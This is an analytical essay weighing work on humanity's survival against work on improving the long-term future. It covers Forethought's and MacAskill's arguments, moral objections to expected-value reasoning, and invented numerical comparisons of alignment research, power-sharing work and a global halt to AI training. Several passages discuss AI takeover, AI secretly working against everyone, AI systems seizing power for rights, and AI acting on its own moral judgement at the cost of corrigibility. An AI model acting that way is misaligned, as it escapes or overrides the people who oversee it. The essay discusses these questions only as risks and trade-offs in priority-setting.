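Work on AI values concerns what AI should do once developers can control its goals. For example, if a president orders an AI system to do something that may violate the constitution, somebody has to have decided how sure the system must be before it refuses. MacAskill wants AI advisers that question their users' aims, as a good human adviser would, and that try to do what is right even if their first idea of it is wrong. Such systems might also treat people better if they escaped human control. But an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people change it or shut it down. MacAskill expects companies to prefer predictable systems that avoid controversy.

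Society could give digital minds too little legal standing or too much. If people own digital minds as they own software today, they may exploit most of the beings who will ever live. But if every AI system has a vote, whichever systems copy themselves fastest will soon win every election. MacAskill says he doesn't know what a good arrangement looks like. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse suggest modest standards, such as letting sentient systems refuse tasks for good reasons. They consider research more urgent than campaigning for particular rights.

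Space matters because the Sun produces roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without going to war. MacAskill expects that, by default, whoever seizes resources first will keep them. He suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks few people would object today. However, the long life of space treaties is also a reason for caution, because a badly written rule could last just as long, and later negotiators might have written a better one with AI advice.

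Leaving better voting methods for AI to work out may not get them adopted, because institutions could resist even superintelligent advice. Researchers have known for decades that the usual method, in which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, represents people's wishes poorly. Most large institutions still use it, because changing the rules would change who has power.

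MacAskill suggests temporary commitments for questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, a law on AI rights could expire after 20 years unless legislators renewed it. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. Expiry dates let people postpone a decision without making the first arrangement permanent by default, but they help only if nobody gains enough power in the meantime to renew that arrangement forever.

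### Why the effects might last

Even a carefully designed institution may not matter in a million years. Past empires and religions have disappeared or changed beyond recognition, so the effects of work on flourishing might also fade over time. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it seems to be a much more reliable way to influence the distant future.

MacAskill answers this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In the past, rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, and inventions or foreign enemies ruined plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could lead to technology that removes these causes of change.

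Suppose a world government wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it, then gives that AGI authority over every military and police robot. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no accident can destroy them all. As the working version learns and changes, the government reloads the original to check that its goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the framers of the US constitution to ask them what they meant.

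Rulers could also live indefinitely or copy their minds. They wouldn't need to oppress citizens they had designed to agree with them. If people settle other star systems and these are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep their shares even without a world government.

A government may be able to hold power for a very long time even before all this technology exists. If it is secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% at every stage, the government has a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, about 10,000 years in total, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, it has about an 81% chance of never falling.

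MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. In the symposium, he called lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first guess was that extinction is at least as likely, though he added that the answer depends a lot on what counts as lock-in.

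People may not be able to steer something even if it will last. MacAskill himself requires that the effects could have turned out differently, that they persist, and that they change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. The mechanisms he describes are mostly evidence of persistence, and weaker evidence that people today can tell which constitution or division of space would still look good in a million years.

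He replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already make such predictions. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing a takeover mainly changes which civilisation fills the future. Someone who thinks nobody can judge which civilisations will be better therefore has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. This is a good reply to complete scepticism, but someone could be fairly confident that AI with arbitrary goals would waste the future and still have no idea whether it would be better for the United States or China to become the dominant power.

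### Whether anyone can steer the future

During the debate week, Davidmanheim (2025) argued in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that people know the most likely sources of existential risk and have at least some ways to reduce them, but have no comparable way to improve the future. He thought most projects would plausibly help in some futures and do harm in others, and that nobody knows how likely each is. If a project improves 55% of surviving worlds by 10 points and makes the other 45% worse by as much, its average gain is only 1 point.

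In the comments, Tyler John answered that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals could determine what happens throughout the reachable universe, so their designers could predictably influence it. Davidmanheim replied that building such agents means solving alignment, which most people would consider work on existential risk. This reply raises a serious problem for the argument that AI makes values last, because good values can't persist through AI that nobody knows how to align. But it doesn't show that all other work can wait, since a dictator could use a solution to alignment as easily as a democracy could.

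Another commenter listed movements that improved the future by changing laws in their own time, including the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage. The success of these movements suggests that projects with visible results now are safer. A rule against secret loyalties in military AI would fit this pattern better than a plan for dividing the galaxies.

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position, and because of it he claims only that work on flourishing is roughly comparable in priority to work on survival. He and Trammell write in Forethought's supplement that if their case fails, "it probably fails here". One reason is that flourishing offers fewer technical fixes. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, while AI rights and the ownership of space require laws and often international agreement. Some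 people will also fight these laws. For example, companies that profit from owning AI systems have reason to oppose giving them rights. Finally, AI systems doing research may later do far more work on problems such as deep-space governance than people could do now.

MacAskill and Trammell still doubt that the whole area is hopeless. Suppose each doubling of resources normally solves a tenth of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than normal. They therefore expect most problems that look at all tractable to differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. This argument only holds if effort brings progress, so it doesn't rule out that a project might make the future worse.

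They are more impressed by the history of AI safety, which they once thought nearly impossible to work on. Researchers made it more practical by studying small versions of the problem in existing systems and founding organisations that could hire people. The problem of flourishing also has small versions, such as choosing the values of current AI models or setting rules for asteroid mining. But AI safety is only one example, chosen because the field grew, and that growth took many years.

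### How much a 90% discount leaves

MacAskill and Trammell think work on late problems can be worthwhile even if it loses 90% of its value, but that depends on the chance of survival. If later AI labour replaced 90% of the researcher's work on sharing power, the value of that work would fall from 1.0 points to 0.1, below the 0.5 from alignment research. An optimist might give the safe world an 80% chance instead of 10%, and keep the close call at 1%. The work on sharing power would then start at 0.80 × 10 = 8 points and fall to 0.8, still above the 0.5 from alignment research.

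The discount should also vary between projects. Preventing a coup might lose little of its value, because the danger comes early and nobody can correct the result later. Designing property law for distant galaxies might lose nearly all its value. A pessimist can therefore reject most work on flourishing but still support work on the few decisions that survivors couldn't revisit.

### How much time there may be

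Because new fields take years to produce results, the comparison also depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought's threshold for the most neglected work was at least three years before AGI, so someone who starts in October 2026 would meet it only if AGI arrives in late 2029 or later.

Forecasts fall on both sides of that date. Thomas Kwa, who worked on measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that changing one assumption in a forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. That assumption is how fast the difficulty of each further doubling in task length grows. The average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 23% of its members to choose the rapid scenario in 2030. In August 2025, Forethought cited forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's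 predictions, of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. These estimates measure different things, and the Metaculus figures are more than a year old, but together they leave serious chances of having less than three years and of having more than ten.

Someone who expects AGI by 2029 has little time to found a new field, but she could still persuade a negotiator to add a clause to a treaty. If she had 20 years, she could build the field first and decide later which problems matter most. Short timelines also weaken the case for new alignment projects, though alignment researchers already have organisations and trained staff.

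It is easier to postpone spending money than to postpone work on institutions. MacAskill suggests that donors could pay AI systems to research these questions as soon as the systems are good enough, when each dollar might buy far more work than it does today. He and Trammell advise many people who want to improve the future to build up skills or savings for now. Colbourn could accept this kind of waiting if it took no effort away from preventing extinction.

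### Work that raises both survival and flourishing

Whether to put survival first matters less for projects that raise both S and F. Limiting secret loyalties in AI could stop a human dictator, and the tests used to find them might also reveal an AI that secretly works against everyone. Treating AI systems fairly could improve their lives and give them less reason to seize power, although granting them too many rights too early could make a takeover easier. Preventing wars and pandemics that would kill billions without causing extinction protects people now. It may also protect the future, since MacAskill expects the survivors of such a disaster to be less trusting and less democratic.

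A project that serves both aims isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose a project raises S by half as much as the researcher's alignment work would, and F by half as much as her work on sharing power would. It would lift S from 10% to 10.5% and F from 50% to 55%, which adds about 0.78 points. That is more than the 0.5 from alignment research but less than the 1.0 from sharing power. If later AI labour would produce most of the gain in F anyway, alignment research would be better than both the combined project and the work on sharing power.

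Slowing AI development has the broadest benefits, because it would give both alignment researchers and lawmakers more time. MacAskill suggests keeping people involved in AI research so that it can't run entirely at machine speed, and requiring safety tests for AI that helps build other AI. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, but he thinks cooperation is possible because neither American nor Chinese leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months, and each side would probably notice if the other sped up.

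Some ways of slowing down could make the future worse. A single project with a large lead would have time to pause for safety, but whoever ran it might end up ruling the world. MacAskill therefore prefers a lead shared by several companies or allied democracies, or a fully global project. Colbourn's moratorium would avoid giving any project such a lead, provided that it covered everyone. It would also give people years to discuss AI rights before anyone built minds that might need them. But during a halt, governments could still make some of the decisions that MacAskill worries about, such as signing space treaties and buying autonomous weapons.

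## Moral objections to ranking strategies by expected value

Colbourn's case for a moratorium was moral as well as strategic, because he wants the people he loves to live. An average over possible futures doesn't capture that wish. If S is 1%, a project that would make surviving futures hundreds of times better may have the highest expected value, even though everyone he loves will almost certainly die.

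### Duties to people now alive

The philosophical view closest to his is person-affecting ethics, which holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. A person who is never born isn't worse off, so this view counts the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today as a loss, but not the absence of the trillions of future lives that extinction would prevent. If each person alive today would lose about 50 years, the total loss would be 400 billion years of life, and raising S by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

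On this view, F measures how well life goes for people alive today, as a share of the best life they could have. A peaceful and prosperous Earth might achieve 90% of that, since it makes little difference to them whether anyone settles 20 billion galaxies. With S at 10% and F at 90%, a 1% cut in the risk is worth 81 times as much as a 1% cut in the shortfall. If F were also 10%, the two cuts would be worth the same. With F at 90%, even an optimist who puts S at 80% should value the cut in risk more than twice as highly, so survival comes first for nearly everyone who holds this view.

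Some versions of person-affecting ethics also count future people who will exist whatever we do, but even these give little reason to improve the distant future unless someone solves the non-identity problem. The problem is that a new constitution or a different economy would change who meets whom and when they have children, and after a few generations it would change who exists. The people in a badly run future could not complain that a better constitution would have improved their lives, because other people would have been born instead.

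Caring only about people now alive doesn't always favor a moratorium. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of those alive. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would end death from disease and old age on arrival. In futures where alignment succeeds, a ten-year halt would then lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of people now alive. If the probability of survival, S, is 10% without a halt, the halt saves lives overall if it raises S above 10.8%, because 92.5% of 10.8% is about 10%. If S starts at 80%, the halt has to raise it above 86.5%. A pessimist who cares only about present people should therefore accept a halt that helps even slightly, while an optimist with the same values might oppose it.

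Concern for people alive today could also lead someone to give up on reducing AI risk and donate to global health instead. However, a catastrophe would cut short the lives that health charities save. If there is a 90% chance that everyone dies in ten years, a child who would otherwise live for 60 more years can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 more years. For someone this pessimistic, saving that child has a quarter of the usual expected benefit.

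### Tiny chances of vast value

Other people accept that future lives count, but distrust any argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit outweighs a guaranteed smaller one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000. She can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research that might, in the very distant future, allow infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value would favour the research even if the chance that her donation makes it succeed were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

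Fanaticism is the claim that, for any modest benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the modest benefit for certain. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse.

Start with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. Reducing that chance by another millionth of itself, in exchange for vastly more lives, seems better again. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. To avoid fanaticism, the donor has to refuse one of the trades, and so hold that no number of extra lives could make up for a trivial loss of probability. (She could instead deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, but that is hard to believe too.)

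Wilkinson finds further problems with rejecting fanaticism. The donor must either let her ranking of two gambles change when every prize in both is multiplied by the same number, or be extremely sensitive to probability. If she is that sensitive, there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, for which an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Her choices may also depend on events she can't affect. For instance, if she gives extra welfare less weight as the world's total rises, she may need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before she can choose a charity. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, similarly finds that rejecting fanaticism across the board is incompatible with holding three principles together, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse.

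Objections to acting on tiny probabilities matter little for a 1% chance of survival, because 1% isn't tiny. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people treated a 1% chance as zero. Some rated a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. He calls this clearly foolish. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and a 1% chance that humanity survives deserves to be taken just as seriously.

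The chance that one person's work decides the outcome is far smaller. If 10,000 people work on alignment and together raise S by one percentage point, each adds one in a million on average. The average is the same whether they raise S from 1% to 2% or from 80% to 81%, so optimists face the problem of small probabilities as much as pessimists do.

The objection that expected value gives too much weight to tiny chances of huge benefits is less serious than it looks. If 10,000 researchers each add a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, together they add a 1% chance. If each of them ignored chances below 1 in 100,000, they would all give up and that 1% would be lost. A rule for ignoring small chances therefore gives different answers depending on whether people apply it individually or as a group. The benefit also doesn't need to be astronomical. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion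 people would save 8,000 lives on average, which is a lot for one career even without counting future generations.

Work on the distant future is more open than alignment research to the objection that it relies on a tiny chance of vast value. If the probability of survival, S, is 1% and a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of improving the future given survival, her total chance of making a difference is 1 in 100 million. Only the vast value of a better future could justify her work. Someone who distrusts such values should therefore prefer alignment research, or global health if she also refuses to combine her chance of making a difference with other people's.

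### The wish to make a difference oneself

Wilkinson discusses the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once. Someone who could take the same long-odds bet millions of times would do well by maximising expected value, but a human life contains too few decisions for the wins to make up for the losses. So a person who cares about what she actually achieves has reason to prefer a safer bet.

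Wilkinson replies that this is reasonable when only her own life is at stake, but that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions. If 10,000 donors each choose between saving one life for certain and an independent 1% chance of saving 200, the cautious policy saves 10,000 lives, while the risky policy saves about 20,000 and is almost certain to do better. The reply is weaker for alignment because the researchers' chances of success aren't independent, since they would all fail if alignment turned out to be impossible.

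Avoiding risk in one's own contribution can also make the world less safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether other people's efforts save 100 lives or none. One project would save 10 lives either way. A second would save 22 if the other efforts fail and none if they succeed. The first project's own result is certain, but choosing it lowers the worst-case total from 22 lives saved to 10.

| | Others succeed | Others fail | Average |
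|---|---|---|---|
| Total saved with the first project | 110 | 10 | 60 |
| Total saved with the second project | 100 | 22 | 61 |

The second project saves more people on average and does the most good when things go badly. But whoever runs it has an even chance of achieving nothing, so someone who wants to be sure of making a difference will choose the first. People with the same motive would also avoid emergency plans for failed alignment, and both of the researcher's careers, in favour of charities whose results they can see.

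### Risk aversion about the far future

A person can instead be cautious about how the whole future turns out. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that this caution can count against preventing extinction. Even if the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, he says, it doesn't follow that people must maximise expected happiness. Many would choose 30 units of something good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, and he considers this perfectly rational.

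Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. The weight of an outcome is R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better), where R describes a person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew's main example is R(x) = x^1.5, which represents moderate risk aversion. Under this function, a 50% chance of 100 units is worth about the same as 35 units for certain.

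He then considers a donation that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and spreads that probability over the other futures in proportion. One unit is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The last two columns below show the calculations for his example.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight | Effect of the donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | +4.8 million |
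| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% | +1.5 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% | About 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million | −15.2 million |

The donation adds about a billion units of ordinary expected value but loses about 9 million under the risk-averse weights. The miserable future is 100 times less likely than the happy one but gets nearly five times the weight. By the same reasoning, a charity that worked towards a painless end to humanity would do good. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

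He shows that the result holds for any probability of extinction, but it depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. Buchak's weights shrink a small chance of a good outcome much more than a large chance. If the miserable future stays 100 times less likely than the happy one, the donation does good at this level of risk aversion when the chance of the happy future is above about 1 in 10,000. If that chance is 1%, the gain from the happy future is ten times the loss from the miserable one. Most people who work on the long-term future would put the chance of the happy future well above 1 in 10,000, so moderate risk aversion gives them no reason to oppose survival.

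Even then, risk aversion strengthens the case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. In Pettigrew's example, a donation that cut the chance of the miserable future by one part in 100,000 would add about 15 million units, whereas the donation to prevent extinction does harm. He suggests that one lesson might be to put more effort into improving the future if there is one, and less into ensuring there is one. The best projects would then be ones that prevent terrible futures, such as one where a small elite enslaves everyone else.

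Pettigrew's second argument is meant to apply even to people who don't mind risk. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and the leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the cautious among them. He argues that since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, we should be cautious on their behalf.

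Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, doubt that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also argue that the non-identity problem undermines the case for considering future people's attitudes, because our choice determines whether those people exist, whereas the climbers exist whatever the leader decides. They conclude that nobody should work to hasten extinction, even if a good deal of risk aversion is justified. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't. Pettigrew replied to him in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), again defending the view that a rational person may be anything from extremely cautious to extremely daring. The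 objections about future people don't affect that view, so the first argument still applies to a sufficiently cautious individual.

### Priority to preventing suffering

A person can think that bad futures matter more than good ones without being averse to risk. On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. In mild versions, a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness, while in the strongest, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

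Suppose the average surviving future contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If both count equally, that future is worth 90. If suffering counts 20 times as much, the future is worth 100 − 200 = −100. F is then negative, and a higher chance of survival makes the expected long-term future worse. Animal welfare gives reasons to take the suffering seriously. Pettigrew points out that while human lives have improved over the past few centuries, the lives of farm animals have become much worse and their number has grown enormously. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) reports that most researchers who study wild animal welfare think these animals suffer more than they enjoy. A civilisation that took farming or wild nature to other planets could multiply this suffering.

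However, expecting a bad future for humanity isn't a reason to oppose alignment research. If survival is worth −100 and an AI takeover is worth −300, perhaps because the AI would create more suffering than people would, preventing the takeover gains 200 units. Preventing a pandemic that would leave the planet without intelligent life, an outcome worth 0, loses 100. For people who put suffering first, the value of preventing a catastrophe therefore depends on how much suffering would follow it. They can also oppose killing, either because they think it is wrong whatever its consequences or because a group that wanted humanity to end would lose the cooperation it needs to protect anyone from cruelty.

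Improving surviving futures is the most natural strategy on these views, but the priorities within it change. Halving the suffering in the example would raise the value of a surviving future by 100 units, while increasing its happiness by a tenth would raise it by only 10. Rules against mistreating digital minds would therefore come well ahead of plans to fill more galaxies with happy ones. If the chance of survival, S, is 10%, the expected gains are only a tenth as large, so a pessimist may reduce suffering more by making an uncontrolled AI less likely to cause it.

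### Not knowing whether the future is good

Each of these views requires some idea of what the long-term future would contain, and Kruus argues that we may have none. Estimates of the value of preventing extinction often assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance after about five years, and even population forecasts rarely extend much beyond a century.

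Kruus describes a state of strong axiological cluelessness, in which we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. Kruus then gives each possibility a 50% chance, with every utopia matched by an equally likely dystopia, so the long-term future has an expected value of zero. One objection is that few human lives seem worse than never having been born. Kruus answers that we can infer little from this about the lives of animals or digital minds, which may greatly outnumber people.

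Preventing extinction would then be valuable only for the sake of people alive now, just as in person-affecting ethics. In the biosecurity estimate that Thorstad reworked, spending $250 billion cuts a 2% risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. If 8 billion people would otherwise lose 50 years each, saving a year of life would cost about $3,100, far above the $100 benchmark for the best health charities. (Kruus gives about $32, because the calculation multiplies by 99% instead of 1%.) But if the same money cut a 90% risk from AI by 1%, a year of life would cost only about $70. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is that high can therefore still put survival first, even if they know nothing about the distant future.

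Complete ignorance about whether the future will be good is also an unstable position, because a slight change of opinion can give the future an astronomical expected value, positive or negative. Kruus calculates how likely the future has to be good for its expected value to reach 10¹⁴ good lives, the lowest figure that longtermists have used to argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value. A probability of 50.01% is enough if 10¹⁸ people will live, but certainty is required if only 10¹⁴ will. With the larger population, a person who lowers her estimate from 50.01% to 49.99% goes from thinking that extinction would be an astronomical loss to thinking that it would prevent an astronomical harm, though nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

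In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) asks why people are confident that preventing extinction is good in the long run. Two experts could consider every argument, including those about aliens and digital minds, and still disagree because they weigh the arguments differently. He calls these weightings judgment calls, meaning intuitions that no further argument supports. Evolution may have favoured people who felt that humanity should continue and grow, whether or not it should. If that explains the optimists' intuitions, those intuitions are poor evidence. This wouldn't show that the future is bad, since pessimists rely on judgment calls too.

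One commenter replied that such stories are too easy to invent. Pessimism might also have helped our ancestors by making them alert to danger, and many people feel no need to create extra happy lives, which is surprising if evolution favoured the opposite feeling. The commenter wanted findings from evolutionary psychology before giving the argument any weight, and Buhler offered none. Another commenter objected that if beliefs based on judgment calls were unjustified, we couldn't be sure that the external world exists. Buhler answered that he was asking only whether these particular judgments are reliable. His challenge is strongest against anyone confident that the far future will be good, and it gives no reason to doubt that the death of everyone alive would be bad.

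Work on flourishing can be justified even if people don't know whether the future would be good overall. Suppose surviving futures are equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Raising the chance of survival then gains nothing on average, but a project that improved the bad futures from −100 to −90 would gain an average of 5 points if humanity survived. Kruus accepts a version of this argument for preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, though that may be harder than preventing extinction. But if people can't tell whether a project would make the bad futures better or worse, there is no basis for work on flourishing either.

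### What the views agree on

The table applies each view to three projects, assuming that AI is likely to kill everyone.

| View | Stop AI from killing everyone | Protect digital minds from cruelty | Divide distant galaxies fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | First priority | Only if it affects people or minds that already exist | Almost no value |
| Tiny chances don't count | Worthwhile if researchers count their chances together | Worthwhile on the same condition, if survival isn't too unlikely | Not worthwhile |
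| Terrible futures deserve extra weight | Good unless excellent futures are extremely unlikely | High priority | Only if it prevents terrible futures |
| Suffering comes first | Good if the AI would cause more suffering than people would | First priority | Only if it prevents suffering |
| Nobody can tell whether the far future is good | Good for people now alive | Good if the effect is predictable | No basis |

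None of these views gives much support to the most speculative work on flourishing, which depends on treating vast numbers of future lives as a benefit. People who hold different views can cooperate, for different reasons, on preventing a takeover that would kill everyone and spread suffering. For the researcher who puts S at 10%, most of these views make alignment research look better than it did in her original comparison. Her work on sharing power would appeal mainly to people who want to prevent tyranny and cruelty.

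People with different moral views would disagree about voluntary extinction. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no more children, and the last generation lived long and happy lives. Someone who counts possible future lives would consider this one of the worst things that could happen. On a person-affecting view, it harms nobody, and for someone who puts suffering first, it might be the best outcome available. The opposite conflict arises if saving the 8 billion people alive today would lead to a future with far more suffering than happiness. On a person-affecting view, we should still save them. On the strongest suffering-focused view, we should do so only if we had a separate duty to them that took priority. Better forecasts of AI could show which of these cases we are in, but not which moral view is right.

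## Three strategies compared with numbers

This example combines unknown difficulty, the value of surviving worlds and a plan that rests on an unlikely assumption in a single calculation. A pessimist and an optimist compare the same three strategies, using numbers invented for illustration.

### The worlds and the strategies

Alignment may be hard, middling or easy, and the pessimist and the optimist disagree only about how likely each case is.

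| World | Chance of survival | Pessimist's credence | Optimist's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| Middling | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| Easy | 99% | 5% | 70% |

The pessimist's overall chance of survival is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 13%. The same calculation gives the optimist about 79%. Both put F at 10% in every world and count a failed future as worth zero, so the value of the future is S times F.

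Strategy A is general alignment research, which adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival in every world. Strategy B is work on sharing power, which raises F from 10% to 10.5% and leaves survival unchanged. Strategy C is preparation for a worldwide halt to AI training. Governments would consider a halt only after alarming failures that happen only in hard worlds, and there is a 5% chance that they would then agree to one. If they did, the chance of survival in a hard world would rise from 1% to 21%.

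### What each strategy gains

The next table shows the average gain from each strategy in each world. The best feasible future is worth 1, so a gain of 0.001 is 0.1% of its value.

| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.00010 | 0.00005 | 0.00100 |
| Middling | 0.00250 | 0.00250 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.00009 | 0.00495 | 0 |

In the middling world, A raises the chance of survival from 50% to about 52.5%, so it gains 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025. B adds 0.005 to F. Because F is multiplied by the chance of survival, B gains most in the easy world. C gains 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.001 in the hard world.

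Weighting each row by a person's credences gives the overall gains.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.00046 | 0.00066 | 0.00080 | C, B, A |
| Optimist | 0.00058 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | B, A, C |

The pessimist ranks C first and the optimist ranks it last, but both prefer B to A. A and B are almost equal in the middling world. A does twice as much good as B in the hard world, but both gains there are tiny. B comes out ahead because of its larger gain in the easy world. To prefer A, someone would have to think the hard world about 90 times as likely as the easy one, and the pessimist thinks it only 16 times as likely.

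Her preference for B over A also depends on how she spreads her credences, even if her p(doom) stays at 87%. If she were sure that the objective chance of survival was 13%, A would gain 0.0012, almost twice as much as B. She instead thinks survival is probably almost impossible but might be almost certain, which lowers movability and cuts A's gain by more than half.

### Changing one assumption at a time

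Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Pessimist's new gain | Pessimist's ranking | Optimist's new gain | Optimist's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has a 30% chance of doing equal harm | B: 0.00027 | C, A, B | B: 0.0016 | B, A, C |
| C needs two more assumptions at 20% each | C: 0.00003 | B, A, C | C: 0.000004 | B, A, C |
| C costs one point of survival in middling and easy worlds | C: 0.0006 | B, C, A | C: −0.0008 | B, A, C |

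None of these changes alters the optimist's ranking, while every one of them alters the pessimist's.

B could do harm if surviving worlds are strange, as they may be when survival is unlikely. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* concludes from this that pessimists shouldn't focus on flourishing. Suppose B has a 70% chance of raising F by half a point and a 30% chance of lowering it by as much. Its average effect is then 40% of the original. B falls below A if the chance of harm exceeds about 15% for the pessimist or about 43% for the optimist, who also has less reason to expect strange worlds.

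The figure of 0.00027 assumes that all the pessimist's surviving worlds are strange. But alignment was easy in 37% of them, and those may look quite ordinary. If B is safe in those worlds and risky in the rest, it gains about 0.00041, slightly less than A. If B is risky only in the surviving worlds where alignment was hard, it gains 0.00064, because those are only 6% of the surviving worlds.

For C, two more assumptions with a 20% chance each multiply its value by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies the same reasoning to Google's safety plan of April 2025, which it breaks into eight conditions that must all hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance, the plan would have a 43% chance of working.

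One of Google's conditions is less demanding because any of several facts would satisfy it. For instance, it might be possible to align the "bootstrapper" AI, an early system meant to help align later ones, or misalignment might be easy to spot. If C likewise needed only one of its three assumptions to hold, it would have a 39% chance of working in a hard world, and would gain 0.0063 for the pessimist and 0.0008 for the optimist. It would then be the pessimist's best strategy by far, and would beat A even for the optimist. C would be almost 200 times as valuable as it is when it needs all three assumptions.

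The campaign for a halt might cause the one-point loss by taking people away from alignment research in worlds where that research would have worked. The pessimist gives those worlds a 20% chance, so her estimate of C's value falls by 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002. She still thinks C is useful, but it now ranks slightly below B. The optimist gives those worlds a 90% chance, so his estimate falls by 0.0009 and he thinks C does more harm than good. If a failed campaign also removed the last 1% chance of survival in hard worlds, the pessimist's estimate would fall by another 0.00076, and she would think C harmful too.

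### Which numbers decide the ranking

The pessimist's choice between B and C is very close. She should switch to B if she lowers her estimate of the chance of a halt in hard worlds from 5% to 4%, or her credence in the hard world from 80% to 76% while keeping middling worlds three times as likely as easy ones. She should also switch if she puts F below about 8.3%, because a lower F makes survival less valuable but doesn't affect the half-point that B adds. That threshold is well inside the 1% to 50% range that Forethought considers reasonable. B would also be the better choice if a failed future were worth 2% of the best one instead of zero.

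A and C are worth pursuing only if survival is, on average, better than failure. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* called it dangerous to assume that every form of survival is better than failure.

The optimist's choice of B is much more secure. C could not overtake B even if governments were certain to agree to a halt in hard worlds. A would overtake B only if F were above about 69%, or if alignment research moved the log-odds about seven times as far.

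These effects on survival and flourishing are guesses. Raising F from 10% to 10.5% adds about 0.054 to its log-odds, so in this example B has about half as much control over flourishing as A has over survival. With equal control, B would raise F to 10.9% and be the best strategy for both people. Forethought warns that such control varies enormously between problems.

The chance of a halt is probably the easiest number to estimate, because forecasters with good records could say how likely governments are to agree by a given date and revise their estimates as negotiations succeed or fail. They would still struggle to tell 4% from 5%. The chance that B does harm is harder to estimate for work on flourishing in general than for one specific law, whose effects people can work through in each kind of surviving world. F is the hardest to estimate, since it depends on moral questions as well as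 forecasts.

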